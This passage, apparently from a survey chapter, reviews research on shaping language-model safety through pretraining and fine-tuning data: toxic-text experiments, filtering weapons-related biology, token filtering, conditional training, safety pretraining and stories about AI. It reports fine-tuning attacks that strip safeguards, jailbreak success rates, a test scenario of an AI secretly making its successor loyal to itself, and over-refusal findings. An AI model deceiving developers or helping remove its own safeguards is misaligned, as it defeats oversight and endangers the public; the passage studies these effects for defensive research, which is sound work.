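To explain why such a model might be easier to correct, Li and colleagues looked at how models represent concepts. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in this space. There are usually more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to lie close together. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for, say, medicine, making the model less toxic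 may also make it worse at medicine.

The researchers measured this overlap, which they call *entanglement*, as

entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept j

where v is a direction of length 1 and the product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a model has three concepts and only two dimensions. If the three lines are spread evenly, they are 60° apart and each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 20° apart, theirs is 0.94, but the third can then lie at 80° to both, with an entanglement of just 0.17. A developer could change that third concept with little effect on the others.

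Li and colleagues trained a tiny Transformer to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, with some patterns rarer than the rest. The rare patterns were more entangled, but as they became more common in the data, their entanglement fell towards the average of the others. By analogy, a model trained on a cleaned corpus might entangle toxicity with unrelated concepts because the corpus contains so few toxic examples.

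The researchers could not measure entanglement this way in OLMo-1B, because nobody can list the concepts it represents. Instead, they trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic statements from the activations of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average with the 25% 4chan model than with the clean one. The 25% 4chan model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters more for correcting the model. This fits the proposed mechanism but does not confirm it, because a concept can be easy to detect and still overlap with others.

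The team then corrected the models in several ways, including *steering*, which shifts the activations of 30 chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table gives average toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts.

| Correction | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
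| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

With every correction, the initially more toxic model became the less toxic of the two. Adding more than 10% 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model.

Part of the difference in the last row came with worse prediction of ordinary text. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss on web text from 2.60 to 2.88, but it raised the 4chan model's from 2.62 to 3.23, which lowers the probability it gives the correct next token from about 7% to about 4% on average. It is fairer to compare models that steering has damaged about equally. The 4chan model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85, close to the strongly steered clean model's 2.88. It scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, compared with 19.8 for the clean model, but 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts,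 compared with 13.3. When the clean model is strongly steered, the 4chan model's advantage is therefore still large on ToxiGen but disappears on RealToxicityPrompts.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. With strong steering, 46% of 200 attacks succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the one trained with 10% 4chan text. This difference could easily be due to chance.

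The researchers overstate their results when they present them as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. Olmo 3 trained on more than 200 times as much text as the models they tested, and some versions are many times larger. They acknowledge that the best share of toxic text might be quite different at that scale. With the ordinary fine-tuning that most assistants go through, the 4chan data improved results by less than two points. Perspective judged all the output, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the models politely agree with a prejudice. 4chan posts are also more informal and conversational than C4, which may explain some of the benefit.

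The experiment does show that a more toxic base model can become a less toxic finished model. Keeping harmful text out of the training data is therefore a poor guarantee of how a model will behave. A model that has read nothing like A's accusation may still agree with it, and may be harder to train not to.

### Removing knowledge of one subject

The argument for removing harmful text is much stronger when the aim is to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning about areas of biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models. A company can check every request to a model it runs itself, but not requests to a model that people have downloaded, which anyone can fine-tune to stop refusing.

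Their filter works in two stages. A program first checks each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive subjects. Over 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the corpus. ModernBERT, a recent encoder similar to BERT, then estimates whether each of the others really deals with a sensitive subject. Because ModernBERT processes only a small part of the corpus, the filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

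The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One trained on the unfiltered data. For another, the researchers skipped the filter's second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of those in a later training stage on selected text. For a third, they used both stages of the filter in that later training stage and removed only about 5% of its documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

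The researchers used a public multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, whose questions are themselves fairly harmless. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, while random guessing would score 25%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options together, and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

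The researchers compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions but slightly worse on the harder version. On these results alone, a developer might reasonably choose circuit breaking, because it doesn't require training a new model.

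The main difference appeared when the team tried to undo the protection by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the scientific text that the filter was meant to remove, over about 10,000 steps. Earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than those with circuit breaking alone, and still scored well below the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly eroded circuit breaking, so a company adapting a model for its own use could remove that protection by accident.

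This is what we would expect from the argument. Circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still has, and a little training can bring it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time.

The filtered model's resistance has limits. The attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining and ran for 17 hours on two chips, so a determined group could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be harder. The test and its accompanying documents, which are mostly harmless, cost over $200,000 to produce. It is unclear how much real expertise such an attack would take.

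Missing knowledge can also be supplied in the prompt, which takes much less compute. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Although they had not learned the facts in training, they could still find answers in a passage, a skill that does not depend on the subject. An assistant that can search the web could do the same with the text it finds.

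Circuit breaking did help here, because it interferes with the model whenever the subject comes up. Models with both protections resisted most attacks better than models with either one, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. The researchers point out that a person with a search engine could often find the passage without a model's help. They also see a possible use for the weakness, since a company that runs its own model could keep sensitive material in a separate database and let only trusted scientists' requests draw on it.

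The researchers also went further than removing sensitive documents and trained models on versions rewritten to teach false biology. This worked no better than filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect the rewritten text familiarised the models with the vocabulary, which made the answers easier to guess.

### Why biology and toxicity gave different results

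O'Brien and colleagues recognized that their success seemed to conflict with earlier findings on toxic text, including the 4chan experiment. Maini and colleagues had also found that models trained on data filtered for harmful content sometimes resisted jailbreaks less well after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien's team tested some of Maini's models, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning for longer either.

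Their explanation is that toxicity and compliance with harmful requests are tendencies, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes it. The ability to be rude can't be removed this way because it doesn't come from any small set of documents.

This hypothesis fits the evidence better than a general rule that removing harmful text works, or that it doesn't, but the experiments differ in too many ways to establish it. The biology models were about seven times the size of the 4chan models, had trained on over 20 times as much text, and were never trained as chat assistants. A direct test would remove a body of facts and a type of conduct from the same corpus and compare how well the effect of each removal lasts.

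Filtering is more likely to fail when the capability being removed depends on many documents and overlaps with material the developer wants to keep. Some developers are considering filtering text about AI itself, based on the same reasoning.

### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents wastes text. A local newspaper, for example, might report that a museum has reopened after its director recovered from pneumonia. A developer who wanted a model to know no medicine would have to delete the whole article or let the model learn from the part about pneumonia. Keeping the article is risky because models can learn from short passages. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but some contained a phrase or two of French, and the model learned some basic French from them.

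Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. They tested two methods. In *loss masking*, the medical words stay in the text as context for predicting other words but don't count towards the loss, just as developers often exclude the user's words from the loss in fine-tuning. In *removal*, the medical words don't count towards the loss either, and a program replaces each one with a placeholder so that the model never processes it.

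To do this, a filter has to classify every word in context, since "virus" may refer to an illness or to a computer program. Labelling enough words by hand would take too long, so the researchers used a tool that breaks down the internal activity of Gemma 2, a Google model, into thousands of features. They found 600 features that respond to medical text. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it, along with any neighbouring tokens that one of the features also responded to. They then trained a classifier that needs much less computation to reproduce these labels.

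The best classifiers were pairs of next-token models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. A small pair reached an F1 of 0.880, and larger versions with more medical papers in their training data reached 0.894. Among masked encoders, ModernBERT, with 395 million parameters, had an F1 of 0.812, and a new model about one-sixth its size reached 0.834 after training on educational web pages.

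The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered text. At every level of strictness they tried, removing tokens hurt the models less at predicting biology papers than removing documents did, when both methods hurt them equally at predicting medical papers.

They expressed the effect on medicine as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

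Removing documents slowed the largest model's learning about medicine by a factor of about 30, and removing tokens slowed it by a factor of over 7,000. The model with tokens removed predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

The exact size of the 7,000-fold slowdown is uncertain. If training data grew in proportion to model size, as is usual in such comparisons, the largest model used roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, the filtered model would then match an unfiltered model smaller than any in the experiment, so the figure seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the measurements.

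The filtered models might also predict medical papers poorly because the vocabulary is unfamiliar, so Rathi and Radford tested the largest models on medical exams. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two of the exams. Removing tokens slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects. On common health questions from the public, asked in a chat format, the models trained without medical tokens scored about a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered model.

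The models' wrong answers show why removing knowledge is not enough for a conversational system. One reply called bone cysts "a type of bacteria", and another listed cancer among the conditions that dry lips might indicate. The models had no medical knowledge, but they had learned from chat data to answer questions, so a developer would still have to train them to decline medical ones.

Judging by the work on toxicity, filtering might have made it harder to teach a model to refuse health questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with documents removed learned the task badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

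The researchers think the token-filtered model could easily learn to refuse questions containing words it had hardly trained on. This rule would not work for toxicity, because most toxic remarks consist of words that also appear in harmless text. The rule is also crude. The same models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to discuss one and refuse the other.

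Token removal was also harder for an attacker to undo. The researchers fine-tuned each large model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. A model that had gone through *unlearning*, post-training meant to erase a subject, needed 1/13 as much of this text as the model with tokens removed, and two-thirds as much as the model with documents removed.

These models are smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because models of this size contain too little knowledge of dangerous subjects to test. Medicine also takes up much more of the web than a narrow weapons-related subject would, so examples for a classifier are easier to find, but there are also more stray fragments that the filter can miss. Token filtering also doesn't prevent a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt, for example by pasting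 in a medical article.

### What developers removed in 2026

Large developers had begun filtering pretraining data for safety by 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how well the filter worked. Two open-weight models from autumn 2026 come with somewhat more detail.

Reflection used fairly routine filters for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company removed duplicates to reduce memorisation, filtered out sexual content and deleted sensitive personal details. It plans to add filters for particular kinds of harm.

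Beam therefore relies mostly on post-training to handle dangerous requests. On average across Reflection's own tests, it refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. It also performs well on sensitive subjects, scoring 52% on 107 questions about practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Anyone who downloads Beam could try to train away its refusals, and the experiments on biology suggest that this would take far less effort than teaching biology to a model that had never learned it. Reflection defends the release by arguing that other open models are about as capable, so Beam adds little to the existing risk.

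Moonshot, a Chinese developer, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Kimi blog as its most capable open-weight model. According to Maier's description of the announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws during post-training. It traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, removed both, and kept the general programming tasks.

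Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each had three attempts to write a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81.0%, so the failure rate doubled but most of the ability remained. Maier notes that the released model was still substantially better at this than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so it gained more from the rest of its training than it lost through the removal.

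The effect was probably small partly because the removal came late. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, and Moonshot describes removing data only from the later stages, so the model may well have read about security in pretraining. The rest of the explanation is probably that exploiting a flaw is much like fixing an ordinary bug. For both, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and test its ideas.

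Maier reports that Moonshot aimed to keep open-weight models from advancing the most powerful hacking abilities available anywhere, and that it considers K3.1 Pro less capable at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot was not trying to make the model incapable of hacking, and wants defenders to be able to check old code with it. A developer who wanted a much larger reduction in hacking ability would probably also have to remove a lot of ordinary programming text, which would make the model worse at programming.

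## What labelling, rewriting or adding text does instead

Deleting a harmful document also deletes anything useful in it, and a model trained without any cruel remarks has no examples of how to answer them. A developer can instead keep the text and label it, rewrite it, or add other text that shows better conduct. The table applies each method to the exchange about the foreign neighbours.

| Method | What the model would train on |
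|---|---|
| Labelling | The original exchange, with a marker in front that means "harmful" |
| Rewriting | "A man decided that his new neighbours were thieves because they were foreigners, and a friend agreed. Neither had any evidence." |
| Adding | The original exchange, plus new conversations in which B asks whether anything has gone missing and says that being foreign is no sign of theft |

Xu and colleagues used a simple kind of rewriting when they replaced unsafe replies with a change of subject. This taught chatbots only to avoid a topic, and later experiments tried to teach them more.

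### Conditional training

In *conditional training*, a program puts a tag recording its score in front of each piece of text. The model learns to predict the text given its tag. When developers use the model, they supply the tag for the kind of text they want.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used two tags, one for good sentences and one for bad. If cᵢ is the tag of sentence xᵢ, the loss is

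loss = − Σ log p(cᵢ, xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁), for every sentence i

Training on tagged text is ordinary next-token prediction with the tags as extra tokens. Suppose 100 training sentences begin "My new neighbours must be", and 40 continue with "thieves" and 60 with "lonely". Without tags, a model learns to give "thieves" a probability of about 0.4. If a classifier tags the 40 "thieves" sentences as bad and the other 60 as good, the model learns a probability near 1 for "thieves" after the bad tag and near 0 after the good tag. If the classifier wrongly tags four of the "thieves" sentences as good, they make up 4 of the 64 sentences with that tag, and the model learns a probability of about 0.06 for "thieves" after it.

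Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. Each model generated 4,096 short texts without a prompt, and the Detoxify classifier estimated the probability that each text was toxic. The average probability was 0.0141 for ordinary training and 0.0011 for conditional training. The conditional model was also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage, so the tags did not seem to harm its performance on ordinary text.

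Deleting text sometimes worked better than tagging it. When the aim was tidy Python code, a model trained on filtered code made fewer style errors than one trained on tagged code and did better on programming problems.

The researchers also tested introducing the tags partway through training. A model trained without tags on the first half of the text and with tags on the rest wrote 0.0018 personal details per character, compared with 0.0013 for a model that had tags throughout. The gap grew when the tags were introduced even later.

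Detoxify also assigned the tags, so the toxicity result has the same weakness as Longpre and colleagues' filtering experiment, in which one classifier both selected the data and scored the output. When InstructGPT generated hostile prompts for the conditional model over ten rounds, the model's toxicity scores kept rising, though it stayed up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model.

Conditional training also depends on how much text the classifier scores at once. Detoxify scored each sentence alone, so it would probably tag A's accusation as bad and B's "I agree" as good. The model would then learn that a good reply can agree with a bad remark.

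### Combining the methods in Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) labelled, rewrote and added text in the training data for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They first scored web pages for harm, from 0 (harmless) to 5. A GPT-4 model scored about 10,000 examples, and they trained a small classifier on those scores. They then scored each page with both the classifier and a general language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and used the higher score so that few harmful pages would be missed.

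Judges of this kind make odd mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team tried but did not choose for the scoring, gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

What the team did with a page depended on its score:

- Pages that scored 0 went into the corpus unchanged.
- For pages that scored 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B wrote new versions that kept the facts and explained the harm, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. One page that offered little more than a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
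- For pages that scored 4 or 5, a language model wrote conversations in which somebody makes a harmful request and an assistant declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. Llama then turned these conversations into articles about ethics, which the team calls moral education.

The rewritten pages alone came to about 100 billion tokens.

In the full version, Maini and colleagues also trained the model on harmful text with a special warning tag scattered through it, at about 5% of positions. Korbak and colleagues had instead used a tag to request good text. As the model writes, a search program called SafeBeam keeps several drafts and considers possible next words for each. It discards the half of these continuations most likely to be followed by the warning tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest. If the tag's probabilities after four continuations are 0.30, 0.12,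 0.02 and 0.01, SafeBeam drops the first two, however fluent they are.

Before any post-training, the ordinary base model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. After the team fine-tuned both on conversations that included refusals, neither complied with many harmful requests, so a developer who tested no further would have seen little reason to change the pretraining data.

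The difference returned when the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety. The ordinary model now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the full safety version with 8.4%. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Maini and colleagues added them one at a time and repeated this test.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
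|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags and SafeBeam as well | 8.4% |

Training only on harmless pages made the model easier to misuse, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that some toxic text can make a model easier to correct. In Maini and colleagues' figures, every other step lowered the success rate: the tags with SafeBeam by 11.6 points, rewriting by 10.2, refusals by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1. They nevertheless write that moral education brought the largest gain. The order of the steps may affect these numbers, because the later additions had less left to correct.

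The last step changed both the training text and the way the model writes, so the table doesn't show the effect of the tags alone. When the team added tags only while fine-tuning an ordinary base model, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. That model also hadn't trained on the rewritten pages, which probably explains part of the difference.

General ability hardly changed. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with ordinary web text and 42.9% with the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education.

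It is less clear whether safety pretraining causes over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Maini and colleagues report a modest increase in over-refusal in their introduction, but in their results they find no increase on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and say the safety-pretrained model was more helpful. A follow-up experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that SafeBeam may explain the increase.

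### When the safety text should enter

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data and model size, and pretrained on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until that point, each model trained only on safe text. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

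| Test | Ordinary generation | With SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | From the start |
| Against automatically generated attacks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam usually works better when the model has had longer to learn the warning tag, which makes sense because it depends on the model's estimate of when the tag is likely. Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and found that an early start made harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart. They suggest that a later start helps in ordinary generation because the model has already learned the language and can attach the safety lessons to it, but they did not test this explanation.

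This seems to conflict with Korbak and colleagues' finding that late tags work worse, but the models' earlier training may explain the difference. Korbak and colleagues' late-tag models first trained on untagged text, some of it toxic, so the later training had to change behaviour they had already learned. Sam and colleagues' models first trained on text without the harmful pages.

Starting later also means training on less safety text, so the experiment changes both the amount and the timing. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text did not consistently make models safer, so the amount alone cannot explain the results. The error ranges for ordinary generation come from sampling replies repeatedly, not from retraining each model, so small differences between 20% and 60% may be due to chance.

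Introducing the safety text early did not make the models worse at ordinary use. On everyday requests, models that received it from the start or after 20% of training complied slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but more of the answers they gave were helpful. Average scores on seven general tests were 37.2% for the model that received the safety text from the start, 36.7% for the one that received it after 20% of training, 35.6% for the one that received it after 60%, and 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text.

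### Stories about how AI behaves

A base model prompted with "You are an AI assistant" continues with whatever its training text makes likely for such a character. Much of what people write about AI concerns machines that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. If a model learns to predict this behaviour from AIs, it may behave the same way when prompted to act as an AI, an effect called *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

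Tice and colleagues tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One trained on unfiltered web text. For another, the team removed most discussion of AI with a deliberately broad blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. AI systems misbehaved in one model's invented documents and behaved well in the other's. Writing these documents with commercial models cost about $500 per billion tokens, while training one model from start to finish cost about $35,000.

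The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety, using articles, essays and podcasts for 2,671 of them and a textbook for the other 1,503. The team then generated thousands of documents about situations similar to those in the first group, but none for the textbook questions. These held-out questions test whether the effect extends to situations that the added documents were not written to cover.

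The team then gave every model the same post-training, based on the Olmo 3 mix. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the post-trained models, the instructions described a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Text about AI | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
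| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Doing both lowered the base model's rate further, from 9.2% to 4.2%, but after post-training the difference was only two points. Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often describe an AI that considers and rejects the harmful option, whereas the filtered model has read almost nothing about such choices.

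The results for the model trained on stories of misbehaving AI are harder to explain. As a base model it chose the misaligned action most often, but after post-training it did so less often than the unfiltered or filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that the early bad examples made the behaviour easier to correct, as Li and colleagues argued about toxic text. But this did not happen reliably when they trained more models with the invented documents only in mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end.

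| When the stories entered | Well-behaved AI, base | Well-behaved AI, post-trained | Misbehaving AI, base | Misbehaving AI, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Mid-training only | 6.0% | 13.8% | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Last billion tokens only | 0.9% | 9.4% | 73.5% | 42.6% |

Adding stories of misbehaving AI late in training left the finished model worse than the unfiltered one, which scored 33.5%. A developer therefore can't count on post-training to turn bad examples into an advantage. The models given these stories late also trained on about a tenth as much invented text, so timing may not be the only cause. In the model that had such stories throughout training, Tice and colleagues found that the rate of misaligned choices fell early in mid-training, although the share of bad examples stayed the same. They have no clear explanation for the drop.

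Adding about 500 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI at the end of training worked almost as well as spreading 5.5 billion throughout, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model.

The models trained with added text scored somewhat lower on ordinary benchmarks. After post-training, the average on seven of these was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one and 45% for the one with good examples throughout. Adding the good examples late gave 47%. The largest drops were on easy science questions, from 85% to 74%, and on everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%. Stories of misbehaving AI also lowered the average, to 46%, so the loss probably has little to do with the message of the stories. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be chance. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a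 follow-up with documents about aligned and misaligned AI, reports no significant difference in general ability between its three models.

### How much the multiple-choice test shows

The results from Tice and colleagues might reflect practice for the test more than a change in the models' character. The researchers generated about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each of the article questions, and included multiple-choice exercises in mid-training so that the models would know the format. A model could learn to recognise the approved answer without becoming more likely to act on it.

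Good examples reduced misaligned choices on the held-out questions from 39.6% to 5.9%, which partly answers this objection. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about many of the same dangers. The right answer is also easy to spot. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time under normal instructions, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

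Random guessing would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the base-model figures of 44.7% for the unfiltered model and 50.8% for the model with bad examples are close to chance. The models that received the stories late in training chose the misaligned action in 67.2% and 73.5% of cases, which is better evidence that stories can teach misconduct.

Other experiments suggest the effect is fairly narrow. Tice and colleagues tried adding public-domain fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. This worked far less well than adding documents about the dangers in the test. They think too much of the stories' text may have been plot, or that a model of this size may be unable to apply lessons from a low-stakes story to a dangerous situation. Adding the targeted documents also barely changed the base models'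 scores on a questionnaire about broad personality traits, such as agreeableness.

The models' improved rates stayed roughly the same after further training on about 729 million tokens of harmless material, made up of Python conversations and multiple-choice questions. But the good examples gave no protection against fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which made all four models misbehave on unrelated subjects.

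To test conduct more directly, researchers need to watch what a model does in a conversation or a longer task. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for realistic tests of this kind. OpenAI's follow-up adds chat and agentic tests to the original questions, and has the model reason before it answers or acts.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an openly speculative post, argues that a more capable model with a good understanding of its own situation might become suspicious of developers who had filled its training data with flattering stories about AI. One commenter replied that the model would need this understanding while it was still training on the stories, or would have to recall them in detail later. Even then, it would have trained on many other invented documents and would have no obvious reason to single these out. The models Tice and colleagues trained are too small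 to settle the question.

### Filtering again with a cleaner model

The experiments with rewritten and added text support keeping some record of harm in the corpus. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) instead proposes filtering out harmful documents repeatedly. A developer trains a model on a corpus, has it score every document against written rules, deletes those that score as harmful, and trains a new model on the rest. The new model then filters the corpus again, and the process repeats.

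Young proves that this process must stop, because each round can only remove documents and the corpus is finite. At that point, the latest model rates every document it trained on as acceptable. This is a weak guarantee, since an empty corpus would also qualify, and Young accepts that a corpus its own model rates as acceptable may not match human values.

The main argument for repeating the process is that the harm left over shrinks quickly. If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, then after n rounds

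fraction of harmful documents left = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.8, 10,000 harmful documents would fall to 2,000 after one round, 400 after two and 80 after three. This requires each new model to catch documents that the previous one missed, although Young says it requires only that the filter's quality stays constant. A filter that made the same judgements every time would remove 8,000 documents in the first round and none in the second.

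False alarms also add up. If each round wrongly removed 5% of the harmless documents still in the corpus, five rounds would remove 23% of them. Young gives a formula to limit the loss of useful text:

share of useful documents kept ≥ 1 − S × (documents both useful and harmful / all useful documents)

where S is the share of harmful documents removed. If a tenth of the useful documents are also harmful, the formula promises that at least 90% of the useful ones will remain. But a filter that deleted the entire corpus would have an S of 1 and keep nothing, so the formula cannot hold unless the filter spares harmless text.

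The proposal depends most on the assumption that a model trained on cleaner text is at least as good at recognising harm. Young argues that such a model would notice harmful text because the text would be unlike anything in its training data. But Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were worse at detecting it. Young acknowledges that if models need to read harmful text to recognise it, repeated filtering could stall or drift. Young also suggests giving borderline documents less weight instead of deleting them, which would keep some examples in the corpus.

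One practical advantage of repeated filtering would be that reviewers could check the result by reading a random sample of the final corpus, whereas nobody can read a model's parameters. Reviewers might still miss harm that comes from a combination of documents, such as a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a guide to logistics.

Young lacked the resources to pretrain models and so did not test the proposal, but asks other researchers to try five to ten rounds with a medium-sized model. The closest precedent Young cites is a single round, in which Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter training data for Llama 3.

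## How a few conversations can change a whole model

A web filter can miss one bad page among billions with little consequence, but missing a few dozen bad conversations in a fine-tuning set is more serious, even though they are also a tiny share of the model's training text.

Suppose developers pretrain a model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with LLaMA3 8B, and then fine-tune it on 10,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each. If the assistant helps with something harmful in 100 of them, those 100 are 1% of the fine-tuning set but only about one part in 150 million of all the training text. They have more influence than the second figure suggests, because the model trains on the conversations last and little comes afterwards to counteract them. The conversations also share one layout, with a marker before each assistant turn, and every later request from a user arrives in that layout.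 Because the loss usually covers only the assistant's words, the model also learns from the conversations which speaker it is.

A few good examples can have just as much influence: thirty longer dialogues were enough to make LIMA much better at following a conversation.

### Fewer than 100 unsafe examples in 10,000

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of including a small number of unsafe examples in training data. They took 10,000 harmless examples from UltraChat, a collection of model-written conversations, and added either 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response or 70 from JailbreakBench. In one unsafe example, a user asks how to make people believe that the Rwandan genocide never happened, and the assistant outlines a disinformation campaign.

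The team fine-tuned three models on the harmless data alone and on each mixture. GPT-4o then graded the models' replies for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies graded 5, first without and then with the unsafe examples.

| Model | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.7% → 9.3% | 62.0% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.3% → 17.3% | 52.0% → 68.0% | 47.3% → 52.7% |
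| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0% → 40.7% | 62.0% → 86.0% | 56.0% → 60.0% |

All nine figures rose, although the unsafe examples were less than 1% of each mixture. The sizes of the increases are rough because the tests seem to have been small. The percentages are consistent with only 30 prompts (10 for XSTest-response) and five replies to each. If so, the rise from 32.0% to 40.7% is equivalent to a change in the replies to fewer than three prompts. The models also complied with many harmful requests after training on harmless data alone, so removing every unsafe example would not have made them safe.

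### Safety lost through harmless data

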